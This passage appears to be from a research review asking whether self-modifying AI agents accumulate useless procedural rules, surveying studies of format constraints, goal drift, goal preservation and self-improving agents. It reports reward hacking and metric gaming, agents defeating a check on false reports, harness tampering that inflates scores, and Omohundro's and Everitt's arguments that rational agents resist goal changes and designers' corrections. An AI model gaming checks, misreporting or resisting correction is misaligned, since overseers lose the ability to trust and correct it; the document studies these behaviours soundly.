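Lalitha A R proposes three measures, ranked from least to most defensible. The first is to give readers only the output and see whether they can do the job it was for. The second is to have experts list the three to five things an output must contain and check for each. The third is to cut text from the end and see when the useful content disappears and when the required structure breaks down. If the hypothesis is right, models will serve the purpose worse in condition C than in condition A, while people will serve it better in C. The draft names three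 confounds: heavily structured tasks may be harder, longer outputs may dilute the useful part, and models may differ in how prone they are to inversion.

Even a clear positive result would not count as ritualism under the four-part test. The user supplies the constraints, so the model has not adopted them, and a single answer is too short for a procedure to persist after it stops being useful. A self-modifying agent comes closer to meeting the test. By the thirtieth night, the library's agent is working under 41 rules that it wrote itself, a set at least as dense as condition C.

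### Whether format rules crowd out the purpose

Lalitha A R's experimental support for the density hypothesis comes from *Hierarchical Prompting Assists Large Language Model on Web Navigation* (Sridhar, Lo and colleagues, 2023). In the experiment, models had to buy products on a simulated shopping site. ReAct, a standard agent design, read each page in full and chose its next action. In the researchers' own design, one prompt condensed the page to what mattered for the purchase, and a second prompt chose the action. On runs of more than 11 steps, ReAct averaged 7.4 points out of 100 and the new design averaged 38.2.

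This doesn't support the hypothesis. Sridhar and colleagues varied how much raw page text the model had to handle, not how many format rules it had to satisfy. The better design has more procedure, since it adds a summarising step before every action. The 7.4 is also partly due to the scoring, which gave zero to any run that went past 20 steps or had five invalid actions in a row. Over all 500 shopping tasks, the averages with the stronger of the two main models were 53.4 and 56.7.

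The better evidence is mixed. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave models 100 competition mathematics problems and asked for the answers in JSON, a format of labelled fields, at several levels of complexity. As the template went from light to medium to heavy, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 90.3% correct to 86.0% and then 55.3%, and GPT-4o-mini fell from 58.3% to 47.1% and then 36.3%. The draft predicts this decline, but Haiku's was mostly due to the length limit. Under the heavy template 49% of its answers hit that limit, and with four times the space it recovered to 84.0%. GPT-4o-mini did not recover, so the template itself seems to have lowered its accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 held steady at first but scored only 60% and 63% in a later rerun of the heavy condition, a drop Fan attributes to changes in the provider's service. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem is also an awkward example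 of inversion, since the draft's fifth condition excludes errors of fact.

Two other results suggest that density is not the right variable:

- Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found that format requests lowered average accuracy in all six models they tested whose weights are public. Three of the four commercial models lost nothing on average when the prompt alone asked for the format.
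- Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, found that one trivial ban, such as "no commas", was enough to make answers much less comprehensive. The average loss ranged from 14% to 48% across seven models and several judges. On one Llama model, banning commas cost 27.0%, and banning colons as well brought the loss only to 29.8%. That looks like a switch to a thinner kind of answer, not a steady rise.

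When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues let models write freely first and then rewrite under the ban, the answers kept 59% to 96% of their length. Fan and Lee and colleagues also recovered most of the lost accuracy by putting the reasoning before the formatting. So the models could still do the task. These results suggest that an agent with a long rule file could take the simple precaution of doing the work first and filling in the forms afterwards.

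*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports the result closest to inversion as the draft defines it. Recent models received a request alone, then the same request with a constraint that a program could check. Answer quality fell when the constraint was added, and fell furthest in the models that complied best. One explanation by DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 out of 10 without a constraint. When the prompt also asked for exactly five numbers, the model returned little except five numbers, which passed the check but scored 2.00 for quality. This isn't quite a means turning into an end, because the benchmark's designers added the constraint and it never served the user's purpose.

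### What an agent has in place of a career

Merton attributed bureaucrats' devotion to rules to their salaries, promotions and pensions. An agent has none of these, but it does have a training history. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Scoring a word count with a program takes far less work than scoring usefulness, so developers have reason to reward what a program can check.

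Yoon and colleagues measured the effect in five configurations of small models. Training on constraint checks alone raised compliance from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100 and lowered answer quality from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. One prompt asked the model to explain a piece of code without repeating any word more than five times. Before training, the model passed the check with a three-sentence explanation, but after training its whole answer was "config". Even answers that had passed before training lost an average of 1.26 points of quality across the configurations.

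That last figure resembles Merton's margin of safety, in which an organisation instils more attachment to a rule than the work requires. The "config" answer gained nothing in compliance. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, had already shown a similar case, in which a model answered a question about flower prices by repeating the required keywords. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes the same pattern in a company's in-house model, whose reward rose while its answers became shorter and less useful. In the work of Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, by comparison, trivial bans did no systematic harm to base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions.

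During training this is metric gaming. After deployment there may be no score left to raise, but the model keeps a habit of putting compliance first. An official can plan around his future career, whereas a deployed model's training is over. If the view is right, then, the developer has to do most of the fixing. Yoon and colleagues tried a reward with a bonus for answers that stayed plausible as replies to the bare request. Compliance rose less than before, to 34.64, but quality held at 4.59. Pyatkin and colleagues also softened the effect by adding a general quality score.

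So training can play the role for a model that a career plays for a bureaucrat, but only some kinds of training do. These experiments also tested only rules that someone else wrote into a prompt. The habit could plausibly extend to rules that an agent wrote for itself, since both kinds reach the model as text in its context.

### How a rule passes from one session to the next

While an office loses the reason for a rule over years, as people retire, an agent can lose it from one session to the next. The reason for the login tests was clear in the session that broke the login page, but the next session has only what the file contains, and the file may include the instruction "run the login tests before and after every edit" without the reason.

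Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, offers a framework for how such files shape later conduct. It divides a persistent agent into five layers that can change:

1. pretraining, which gives the model its basic abilities;
2. post-training, which shapes its default behaviour;
3. self-narrative, meaning files in which the agent describes its role and manner;
4. memory;
5. changes to the weights that come from the agent's own activity.

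The third and fourth layers belong to the scaffold. An agent that loads its self-description into every session acts on an edit immediately, whereas people often ignore the resolutions they write. Tallam therefore compares such a file to a constitution. The paper also describes a ratchet, in which the notes an agent wrote under an edited version keep affecting what it does if someone reverses the edit late.

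Tallam puts the difficulty of governing a layer into a formula:

g = μc(1 − r) / (o + ε)

Here μ is how fast the layer changes, c is how strongly it affects behaviour, r is how easily people can reverse it, and o is how easily they can observe it. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. With illustrative rather than measured values, self-narrative scores 0.02 and memory 0.61. A rule file would presumably score low too, since anyone can read it and delete a line, but the notes that accumulated around the rule are harder to trace.

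Tallam tested the ratchet on GPT-4.1-mini, with GPT-4.1 as judge. The original self-description called for careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty, and the edited one called for short, decisive answers. Under the edited version, the agent held practice conversations with users who wanted speed, and it could store them in memory. Then Tallam restored the original description but left the memory in place. On five workplace problems, the judge scored how strongly the decisive style showed, from 1 to 7:

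| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Original description, no memory | 2.0 |
| Edited description, no memory | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memory | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memory kept | 5.4 |

The share of the change that survived is (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68, or about two-thirds.

The experiment is small and, more importantly, is missing a control. The practice users asked the agent to remember that their team valued speed over completeness. An agent that stored the same requests but kept its original description throughout might also have scored above 2.0, and rightly, since it would be doing what its users wanted. Tallam did not test this. The result shows that stored notes can outweigh a restored self-description, but not that the earlier edit caused the score. The experiment also didn't measure whether the agent served its purpose less well.

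*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) shows that an inherited record can lead an agent away from its stated goal. Recent agents had to maximise profit for a fictional hedge fund, and they kept to that goal well under pressure. But when they started from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued the drift instead of correcting it. A log of past sessions is a similar record, although the library's agent inherits its own log rather than another agent's.

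*From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (Zhou, 2026) describes the closest case to an agent burdening itself with useless rules. After each wrong answer, the small model Qwen3-8B had to pick one of five error types and write a correction rule, which was stored in memory for the next attempt. It diagnosed a formatting error in 96 of 100 first diagnoses, and in 58 cases it repeated that diagnosis on every attempt. It ended with 38% of questions right, compared with 50% when it could reflect in free text, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.059). The model wrote the rules itself, and each new failure was a sign that they weren't working. But Zhou required the model to use this format, and most of the rules had never helped, so they can't have outlived their usefulness.

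### Which mechanisms carry over, and what they predict

Trained incapacity and the unrevisited rule apply to agents with the least adjustment. Running tests before and after every edit is standard good practice, and a model trained on many examples of it may keep doing it where it serves no purpose. An unrevisited rule does more harm in an agent than at Stanford, where a forgotten regulation could sit unused in a binder, because an agent reads its whole file every session and follows the outdated rule again.

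The problem of remote results applies to agents in a modified form. The library's agent sees its overall result, the load time, every night. It can't see how much any single rule contributes to that result, but it can see immediately whether it followed the rule.

Selznick's account of departments applies only partly to a single agent, which has no specialists with outside allies but does divide its work into subgoals. *Technical Report* (2025), an evaluation of goal drift, gave agents the goal of minimising emissions and first had them pursue profit as a means to it. All the agents drifted further from the original goal when the profit phase was longer, though by very different amounts. This is goal displacement but not ritualism, because profit is not a procedure.

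Users and automated graders resemble Meyer and Rowan's audience when they read an agent's report but cannot judge the work. A thorough write-up could then win their approval by itself. A procedure that the agent adopted for show would fail the second condition of the test, just as one adopted by an office would.

Crozier's circle probably does not apply to agents. It depends on staff who want protection from favouritism, and on a gap between the people who see errors and the people who can change the rules. The library's agent has no such wish for protection, and there is no gap because it both reads the log and can edit the file. Something like the gap might reappear between sessions if the agent treats old rules as settled.

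Two causes of goal displacement in bureaucracies don't apply to agents. The rules Gouldner studied survived because they eased resentment between foremen and workers, and an agent's scaffold contains no such relationship. A supervisor tired of checking an agent may write it a standing rule, but then the agent did not adopt the rule itself. The party officials Michels described lived off the party, and an agent earns no living from its task. An agent that protected its own existence would be displacing its goal, but this would not be ritualism, because the agent could drop any procedure to protect itself.

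None of these experiments tested whether an agent that had adopted a useful procedure would drop it once it became useless. The predictions below are inferences about what such an experiment, or long observation, would show if each mechanism were at work.

| Mechanism | Transfers? | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Devotion to rules | Partly, through training | Given the same file, a model with more training on checkable constraints keeps a dead rule longer |
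| Trained incapacity | Yes | A dead rule that resembles standard practice outlasts an equally useless odd one |
| Survival of the organisation | No | – |
| Goals of departments | Partly, through subgoals | The longer a subtask lasts, the more slowly the agent returns to the main task |
| Rules in place of supervision | No | – |
| Rules that breed rules | Doubtful | Rules are added faster as the file grows |
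| Procedures for legitimacy | Partly, where someone judges reports | Steps that reviewers can see persist, and hidden ones lapse |
| Rules nobody revisits | Yes | Dead rules with no recorded reason last longest, and a scheduled review removes them |
| Scored outputs | Yes, as metric gaming | The procedure changes as soon as the score does |

Training and inherited notes would often produce the same behaviour, but an observer could tell them apart by swapping the model or the file. The library could give the 41 rules to a different model, and give the original model an empty file with the same task and the notice about logins. If the second model also runs the tests for the dead page, the ritual comes from the file. If the original model soon writes new tests for that page, the habit comes from the model, and cleaning up the file will not stop it for long. The library would have to clear the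 session notes along with the rules, because an agent that reads thirty nights of test reports may put the rule back.

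## The view that goal preservation and scoring prevent it

All the mechanisms that carry over to agents require the agent to keep a useless procedure that it could delete any night. There are two reasons to expect the agent to delete it. First, an agent that judges changes to itself by its present goals has reason to reject changes that would abandon them. Second, if developers keep the versions of an agent that score best, a version that spends time on useless steps should lose to one that doesn't. These arguments come from research on goal drift and self-improvement, not ritualism, so the results bear on useless procedures only indirectly.

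### Omohundro's case for goal preservation

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper for a 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives". By this he meant tendencies that appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His argument runs as follows:

1. A system that seeks a goal does better if it understands how it works and improves itself.
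2. To improve itself, it has to make its goals precise. In *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), on his website Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro gives the example of a machine that should play both chess and checkers and has to weigh one against the other. A utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for its desirability, settles such conflicts.
3. The system then comes to act roughly like the rational agent of economics.
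4. It therefore protects its utility function from modification, because a future version with other goals would do less for the present ones.

The last step matters most here. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), from the same website, a chess robot resists being made to care about checkers too, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro allows for rare exceptions. For example, a system that expects to be shut down might accept altered goals if they preserve some of the original ones, and a very poor system might take payment to promote a marketer's products.

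If this is right, the library's agent should refuse to replace "load in under one second" with "keep complete test records". But it never faced that choice, because its goal stayed the same for thirty nights while the rules around it multiplied. The argument therefore needs to cover changes to procedures as well as changes to goals.

### Three ways to value a rewrite

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) cover both in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, every action has two parts. One does something in the world, and the other selects the policy (the agent's complete rule for choosing actions) that the agent will use at the next step. Rewriting a checklist changes the policy, and rewriting the goal changes the utility function, which then changes the policy too. The agent adds up utility over all future steps, multiplying by the discount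 factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once more for each successive step, so that earlier utility counts for more.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent by how they value an action:

- Hedonistic: Q = E[u(t+1) + γV(π)]
- Ignorant: Q = E[u(t) + γV(π)]
- Realistic: Q = E[u(t) + γV(π(t+1))]

Q is the value of the action, E means the expected value, and V is the value of everything afterwards, calculated in the same way. The agent's present utility function is u(t), and u(t+1) is the one it would have after the change. The policy the agent assumes it will keep following is π, and π(t+1) is the one the change would install. So a hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever goals it will have then. Ignorant and realistic agents both judge it by their present goals, but only the realistic agent foresees that a change will affect its later conduct.

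Suppose the library agent's utility for each night is the share of the next day's searches that load in under one second. Under its present rules, that share is 0.5, and γ is 0.9. The agent considers a rewrite that would make filing a complete test report its goal and install rules that leave little time for the search page. If it made the change, the share of fast searches would fall to 0.1 from tomorrow. The agent files a complete report every night under either set of rules, and tonight's work on the page is already done.

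All the nights after tonight have a combined weight of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9, so keeping the present rules is worth 0.5 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.0. The value of the rewrite depends on the kind of agent:

| Agent | Keep the rules | Adopt the rewrite | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5.0 | 1 + 9 × 1 = 10.0 | Adopt |
| Ignorant | 5.0 | 0.5 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.0 | Either |
| Realistic | 5.0 | 0.5 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.4 | Keep |

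Everitt and colleagues prove a general result for each of the three types of agent. A hedonistic agent's optimal choice is to install a utility function that gives every outcome the top score. Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its own utility to 1 forever, after which it has no reason to play well. An ignorant agent places the same value on an action whether or not it comes with a self-modification, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy switches only to policies that do equally well by its original utility function, at least in the situations it reaches.

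The result for realistic agents allows changes that don't affect the value. Suppose the library's agent considers a new rule to sign each log entry. If signing takes no time, the value is 5.0 with or without the rule, and a realistic agent may either adopt or reject it. If signing takes enough time to lower the share of fast searches to 0.49, the value falls to 0.5 + 9 × 0.49 = 4.91 and the agent rejects the rule. It would also delete an existing rule that lowered the value by the same amount. Ritualism requires harm to the purpose, so an ideal realistic agent that knows how much harm its rules do can't be ritualistic, though it can accumulate any number of excess rules that do none.

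This strong conclusion depends on strong assumptions. The agent must find the best policy at the start and know what every modification would do to it. Its utility function and its beliefs about the world must not depend on the modifications themselves, so, for instance, it doesn't count self-modification as bad in itself. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the original utility function captures what the designers want, and they leave out the possibility that the agent tampers with the information it receives.

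They also list some drawbacks of realistic agents. Such an agent resists designers who try to correct a faulty utility function. It may also modify itself to stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers expected utility in the short run. Testing a procedural rule means working without it for a while, so an agent that wrongly believes in a rule could keep it indefinitely and still be acting optimally by its own beliefs.

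Everitt and colleagues also observe that, in the standard model without self-modification, any policy is optimal for some utility function, namely one that assigns maximum utility to acting as the policy prescribes. This counts against the optimistic view, because a perfect ritualist is then perfectly rational, with "follow the checklist" as its goal, and goal preservation would protect the checklist.

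### Whether a line of text is a goal

The agents in these proofs calculate with their utility functions. The library's agent instead has a sentence about load time, stored in the same kind of file as its 41 rules, and a language model reads both as text. Nothing guarantees that the sentence outranks the rules. The agent could check each proposed rule against the sentence, which would roughly amount to judging by present goals. But it would also need to predict the rule's drawbacks on later nights to be realistic in Everitt and colleagues' sense, and its file shows little sign of that. It resembles the ignorant agent, which has the right goal but overlooks how its edits will change its future behavior.

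The AI researcher Ben Goertzel addressed the question in July 2026. Goertzel, in *Goals That Grow Back*, asks what happens if someone deletes the sentence that expresses a system's goal. He distinguishes three grades of having a goal:

- A goal is *stored* if a sentence expressing it exists somewhere in the system.
- It is *stable* if something constrains the system's deliberate changes to itself so that they don't drift away from the goal.
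- It is *possessed* if the system's ordinary processes would regenerate it after a deletion, including its control over behaviour.

On this scale, a goal in a prompt is merely stored. Goertzel argues that a language model could just as easily follow a prompt with the opposite goal, apart from guardrails that people can usually get around. The proof about realistic agents concerns something close to stability, so it applies to a merely stored goal only if the scaffold checks edits against that goal.

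Goertzel proposes to measure possession by experiment. Researchers would copy a system into a sandbox and damage it in controlled ways, such as deleting the statement of the goal, erasing the memories that support it, or cutting its links to action. They would then record whether the goal returns and how long that takes. A goal's "regenerative depth" is the amount and kinds of damage from which it can recover. Researchers could test that measure by checking whether it predicts recovery from kinds of damage not used to calculate it. Goertzel believes that his team's OmegaClaw agents, which keep a long-term knowledge graph, can possess goals, and that the agents he runs on another system, OpenClaw, are much less able to. But he reported no such experiments, and wrote that they would follow soon.

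He also argues that neither a check on deliberate changes nor a capacity for repair is enough alone. A system with a perfect check but no repair slowly loses its goals through forgetting and corruption, which bypass the check. A system with good repair but no check can lose them in one step by approving a change that is too large.

A reader's comment below the essay points out that regeneration can't distinguish damage from a justified correction. This is also true of procedures. If someone deletes the login tests and the agent rewrites them from its old reports, it has restored an obsolete rule by the process that Goertzel wants for values. His experiment could therefore test for ritualism if researchers ran it twice, once on the goal and once on the procedure. Restoring the procedure but not the goal would suggest ritualism.

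### The Self-Taught Optimizer

The argument from scoring assumes much less about the agent. The agent needs no stable goal or foresight, as long as something outside it compares results and keeps the better version.

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, provided an early demonstration. Their system starts with a short program called the seed improver. Given a piece of code and a way to score it, the seed improver asks a language model for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score. Zelikman and colleagues then had the improver work on its own code, for which they needed a way to score improvers:

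û(I) = (1/n) × Σ u(I(u, s, L))

Here I is the improver, L the language model, s the starting solution to a task and u that task's score. The sum runs over n tasks, so an improver's score is the average score of the solutions it produces. Each round then feeds the latest improver to itself:

I(t) = I(t−1)(û, I(t−1), L)

The system also limits how often an improver may call the model and the scoring function. An improver that uses calls on a pointless step has fewer left for finding good solutions, so it should score lower and lose.

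With GPT-4, the average score on the main test task rose over one to three rounds. The task was to predict labels computed from a hidden subset of bits when some of the example labels were wrong. Zelikman and colleagues also applied one improved improver, unchanged, to five other tasks, and it beat the seed on all of them. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on one set of logic puzzles, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on an assignment problem. With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, average scores fell over successive rounds. These results are old, since the GPT-4 version dates from March 2023, but the decline with weaker models still shows that the best of several candidates isn't necessarily an improvement.

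Selection also removed procedures the researchers wanted to keep. The seed program included limits on the number of calls, but the researchers did not strictly enforce them. Most generated programs complied at first, but those that ignored the limits scored better, so the improver picked them. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes something similar in agents that write computer-checked proofs. For most of the run, the agents discussed verifying each part of a proof separately but put it off, because the score depended only on whether they solved the problem. The agent with the highest raw score wrote out the exact fix this verification needed and then skipped it.

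Both cases support the claim that agents under selection drop steps that don't raise their score. They also show that a score can't be used to tell a useless step from a valuable one whose benefit it doesn't measure. The library would want to keep its login tests until the ninth night, but if the score counted only load time, selection might have removed them on the sixth.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

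The system that Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe keeps a whole population of agents. It replaces the Gödel machine's demand for proof with tests on programming tasks, and it works in a cycle:

1. It keeps an archive of agents, which starts with a single simple one.
2. It picks a parent from the archive. Agents with higher scores and fewer offspring are more likely to be picked, but every agent has some chance.
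3. The parent's logs from failed tasks serve as the basis for a proposed improvement, and the parent edits its own code to carry it out. The result is a child agent.
4. The child attempts ten tasks. If it does well enough it attempts fifty more, and in one of the two experiments the strongest agents went on to a total of 200.
5. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code. It doesn't have to beat its parent.

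The agents can't edit the archive or the rule for choosing parents. This matters because selection is no protection if an agent can alter the evaluation.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of faults in real Python projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These results are from 2025, and newer models have since overtaken the ones used, but the results are still useful as evidence about the method. Zhang and colleagues found that the system did worse when it always edited the latest agent instead of choosing from an archive. The improvements also carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks with the first agent's scaffold and 59.5% with the evolved one.

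Many of the improvements added steps to the agents' procedure. For example, the evolved agents made several attempts at a task and used another model to choose the best one. An observer counting steps would have seen a more elaborate workflow, but the added steps improved performance enough to justify them.

The lenient rule for entering the archive is deliberate. At two points on the way to the best SWE-bench agent, a child scored lower than its parent, and a stricter rule would have thrown away a line that later produced the winner. But the same leniency lets a useless step in, so removing it depends on the choice of parents. According to He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, an agent with score s and c children becomes a parent with probability proportional to

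σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Among agents with no children, one that scores 50% is about ten times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 20%, but only about 5% more likely than one that scores 49%. So a procedure that ruins performance will soon disappear, but one that lowers the score by one point hardly affects an agent's chances. On sixty tasks, one point is less than one task, and He estimates that random variation between runs could have a standard deviation of up to 3.3 points.

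*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which the agent can also edit the procedure for making modifications. *DarwinX* (2026) selects variants more strictly. It lets a variant become an ancestor only if its possible losses are bounded, repeats the evaluation before trusting a result, and checks that a promoted variant still solves the tasks its predecessor could.

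### When a change is safe to adopt

A change can fix the failures that prompted it and still break tasks that used to work. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, derive a condition that guarantees a net gain. Let J be an agent's average reward over the tasks its users bring, Z the share of those tasks on which the current agent fails, and L the amount that a proposed change adds to J through the failed tasks. If the change alters rewards on the successful tasks by no more than δ on average, then

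J(new) − J(old) ≥ L − (1 − Z)δ

The change is therefore safe to adopt if L is greater than (1 − Z)δ. For example, if an agent fails on 40% of tasks and δ is 0.05, the change must contribute more than 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 through the failed tasks. Since those make up 40% of the total, it must raise their average reward by more than 0.03 / 0.4 = 0.075.

Nobody knows the true values of L and Z, so Cai and colleagues turn the condition into a test, called Two-Gate validation, that uses a sample of tasks. A change passes if its estimated contribution on failed tasks is large enough, its estimated effect on successful tasks is small enough, and the guaranteed gain stays positive after allowing for errors in the estimates. The test puts a known upper limit on the probability of adopting a change that doesn't really help, and the guaranteed gains add up over successive updates. For this to work, the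 evaluators have to refresh their reference data after each adoption.

A useless step can't satisfy the condition by itself, because it adds nothing on failed tasks. This is better protection than the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive offers. But deleting a useless step adds nothing on failed tasks either, so the deletion also fails the condition. Because the rule is strict about any change, it favors whatever is already in the scaffold.

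The bias gets worse as the agent improves. An agent that succeeds on 96% of tasks has at most 0.04 of reward left to gain, but with δ at 0.05 a change has to contribute more than 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.048, so no change can pass, whether it adds a rule or removes one. Cai and colleagues propose another rule that replaces the full allowance δ with evidence about each candidate's own losses. This rule can validate smaller gains, but it still requires a gain. A developer who wanted to remove useless steps would need a separate rule for deletions that accepts a simpler scaffold if it does no worse within some margin.

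### Steps too cheap to lose

Useless steps can enter a scaffold under any of these rules if they arrive with something useful. An edit that fixes a search tool may also add two lines of useless advice, and the score applies to the whole edit. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) found that in two of eight cases an evolved agent was less reliable than a version with only some of its changes. Changes can also survive because they have almost no effect. With Mixtral, Zelikman and colleagues observed mostly small and harmless changes, such as better documentation.

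A useless step is removed only if a version without it appears and scores noticeably higher. Neither is guaranteed. In one experiment, an agent's instructions included a planted rule that had no effect, and only 1 of 28 revisions made in response to a specific failure removed it. Many benchmarks count only solved tasks, so a step that takes a few extra minutes doesn't lower the score unless the agent runs out of time.

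A score could penalize time and effort. Goertzel's *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* proposes comparing a system with and without each new mechanism, taking cost and delay into account. A group of agents that sends ten times as many messages to produce the same result should score worse. But the tests for this did not yet exist when he described them in August 2026.

Even with such a score, small inefficiencies are hard to detect one at a time, and they add up. *SkillZip* (2026) reports that files of stored skills grew to about 5.2 times their original length over five rounds of self-improvement, although each update may have been useful locally. The library agent's 41 rules take 95 minutes of each night's two-hour session, or about 2.3 minutes (2%) each. If the library scored the agent with and without rule 23, the difference would probably be too small to distinguish from ordinary nightly variation,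 as it would for most of the other rules. Together the rules use almost four-fifths of the session, but to find that out, the library would have to test a version that drops many of them at once.

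## The view that the likeness hides different faults

The first two views treat a bloated rule file as one fault and disagree about how often it will occur. A third view holds that agents do produce such files, but that few of them are ritualistic. Most come from metric gaming, caution about deleting rules whose reasons are lost, or activity without a goal. Any of these can lead an agent to spend a night on procedure, but each fails a different condition of the four-part test and needs a different repair.

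### Caution, idle activity and imaginary failures

A cautious agent does not meet the condition about signs. It finds the login-test rule in its file with no reason attached, and keeps it because a broken login page would be worse than a few wasted minutes. The library could tell caution from ritualism by writing beside the rule why it was added and that logins have since moved elsewhere. A cautious agent would then delete the rule, while a ritualistic one would keep it. Caution may well be common, since *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that models maintaining a prompt kept it close to its minimum size when they could read why each instruction was there. But caution only partly excuses the library's agent, because it might explain why the agent kept the old tests but hardly explains why it added a template and a weekly review.

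An agent with no assigned task fails the first condition, because it has no purpose for a procedure to harm. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents alone on a simulated island took up a wide range of activities although nobody had given them a task, and someone who read only their logs might mistake some of this for ritual. An observer can check by assigning a task. If the agent drops the activity to do the task, it was filling time. If it continues the activity and does the task worse as a result, it now has a purpose that the activity harms, and the other three conditions apply.

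Some useless procedure fits none of these explanations. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Guardrails*, had language models review records of a simple board game and choose which guards to add to the player's scaffold. One guard blocked a kind of illegal move that the game could not generate. When the researchers inserted that move by hand, all five models switched the guard on in every run. When all the moves were legal and showed no pattern, none of them did. But when a square happened to recur in some of the legal games, the guard went on in 15 of 60 runs, and the models cited violations that had never occurred. (One model accounted for 11 of the 15, so the habit may not be widespread.)

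Adding the guard can't have been metric gaming, because the score was the share of games left without a failure, which was already 1 with no guards, so no guard could raise it. Nobody had forgotten the guard's reason either, because the guard was new and had never had a good one. On the four-part test it was an excess rule from the start, because it never helped and did no harm to play. An observer could identify such a rule by checking whether the failure it guards against ever happened.

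### How metric gaming treats procedure

An agent that games a metric usually fails the third condition, because it keeps a procedure only while the procedure improves its score. Suppose the library kept whichever version of the scaffold logged the lowest load time. An agent gaming that figure might bring it down to 0.9 seconds while readers still waited 2.6. It would have no reason to keep the login tests or the write-ups, which take time and don't improve the score. In the original case the logged time didn't change, so the agent's fault was something other than gaming the load time.

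Self-modifying agents have gamed their metrics in practice. In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce agents' false reports of having used their tools. One agent scored highly by defeating the check, and the false reports remained. Another made some progress without gaming the check. The agents gamed it more often when they could see its code while modifying themselves. In an earlier study included in *SpecBench* (2026), agents optimised code over many steps, and the share of cases in which the score improved without any gain on the real task rose from 26.4% at 10 steps to 57.8% at 100.

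Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, offer a mathematical model of why more optimisation can make this worse. Each member of a population takes action a with probability f, and action b otherwise. Action a succeeds with probability p, and b succeeds whenever a would fail. The population grows fastest when f equals p, and any other f lowers its growth rate by

R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

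Suppose a succeeds 70% of the time, but the evaluator assumes 50%. A population that starts at f = 0.65 is nearly right, with a loss of only 0.006. As the population learns from the evaluator, f moves towards 0.5. The loss as the evaluator calculates it falls from 0.047 to zero, while the real loss rises to 0.082. Lo and Zhao prove that trying more variants in each generation only speeds up the move towards the wrong target. The population in this model goes wrong because it adapts so readily, whereas Merton's complaint about officials was that they were too rigid.

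### An audit of five systems

Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, examined the published records of five systems. They define harness tampering as edits to a scaffold that make an agent look better without making it better, or that break other conditions of integrity, such as staying within permitted access or keeping complete records. They sorted each finding by the operation it affected, such as scoring an agent or recording its results, and by which of seven obligations it broke.

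The researchers used a language model as the auditor and tested it on edits whose status they already knew. They took recorded scaffold changes from three of the systems and had GPT 5.6 Sol insert one to five pairs of edits into each. The two edits in a pair were in the same place and appeared to do the same job, but only one broke an obligation. People then checked a subset. The auditor had to identify the lines that were tampering in 1,801 samples built this way. GPT 5.6 Luna caught 74.9% of the planted tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the planted harmless edits. Sol caught 86.7% but flagged 9.3% of the harmless edits and cost about 31 times as much, so the researchers chose Luna.

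| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Average findings carried by the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Unknown |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| DGM (Darwin Gödel Machine) | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

ADAS searches for new agent designs, and AFlow searches for new workflows. The agents in ScientistOne, an automated research system, edit their workspaces and some shared settings, but the system doesn't evolve its own scaffold. HyperAgents, introduced in *Hyperagents* (2026), can change even its own mechanism for self-modification. In its runs, 59% of the findings concerned evaluation, meaning edits to how the system scored an agent's output.

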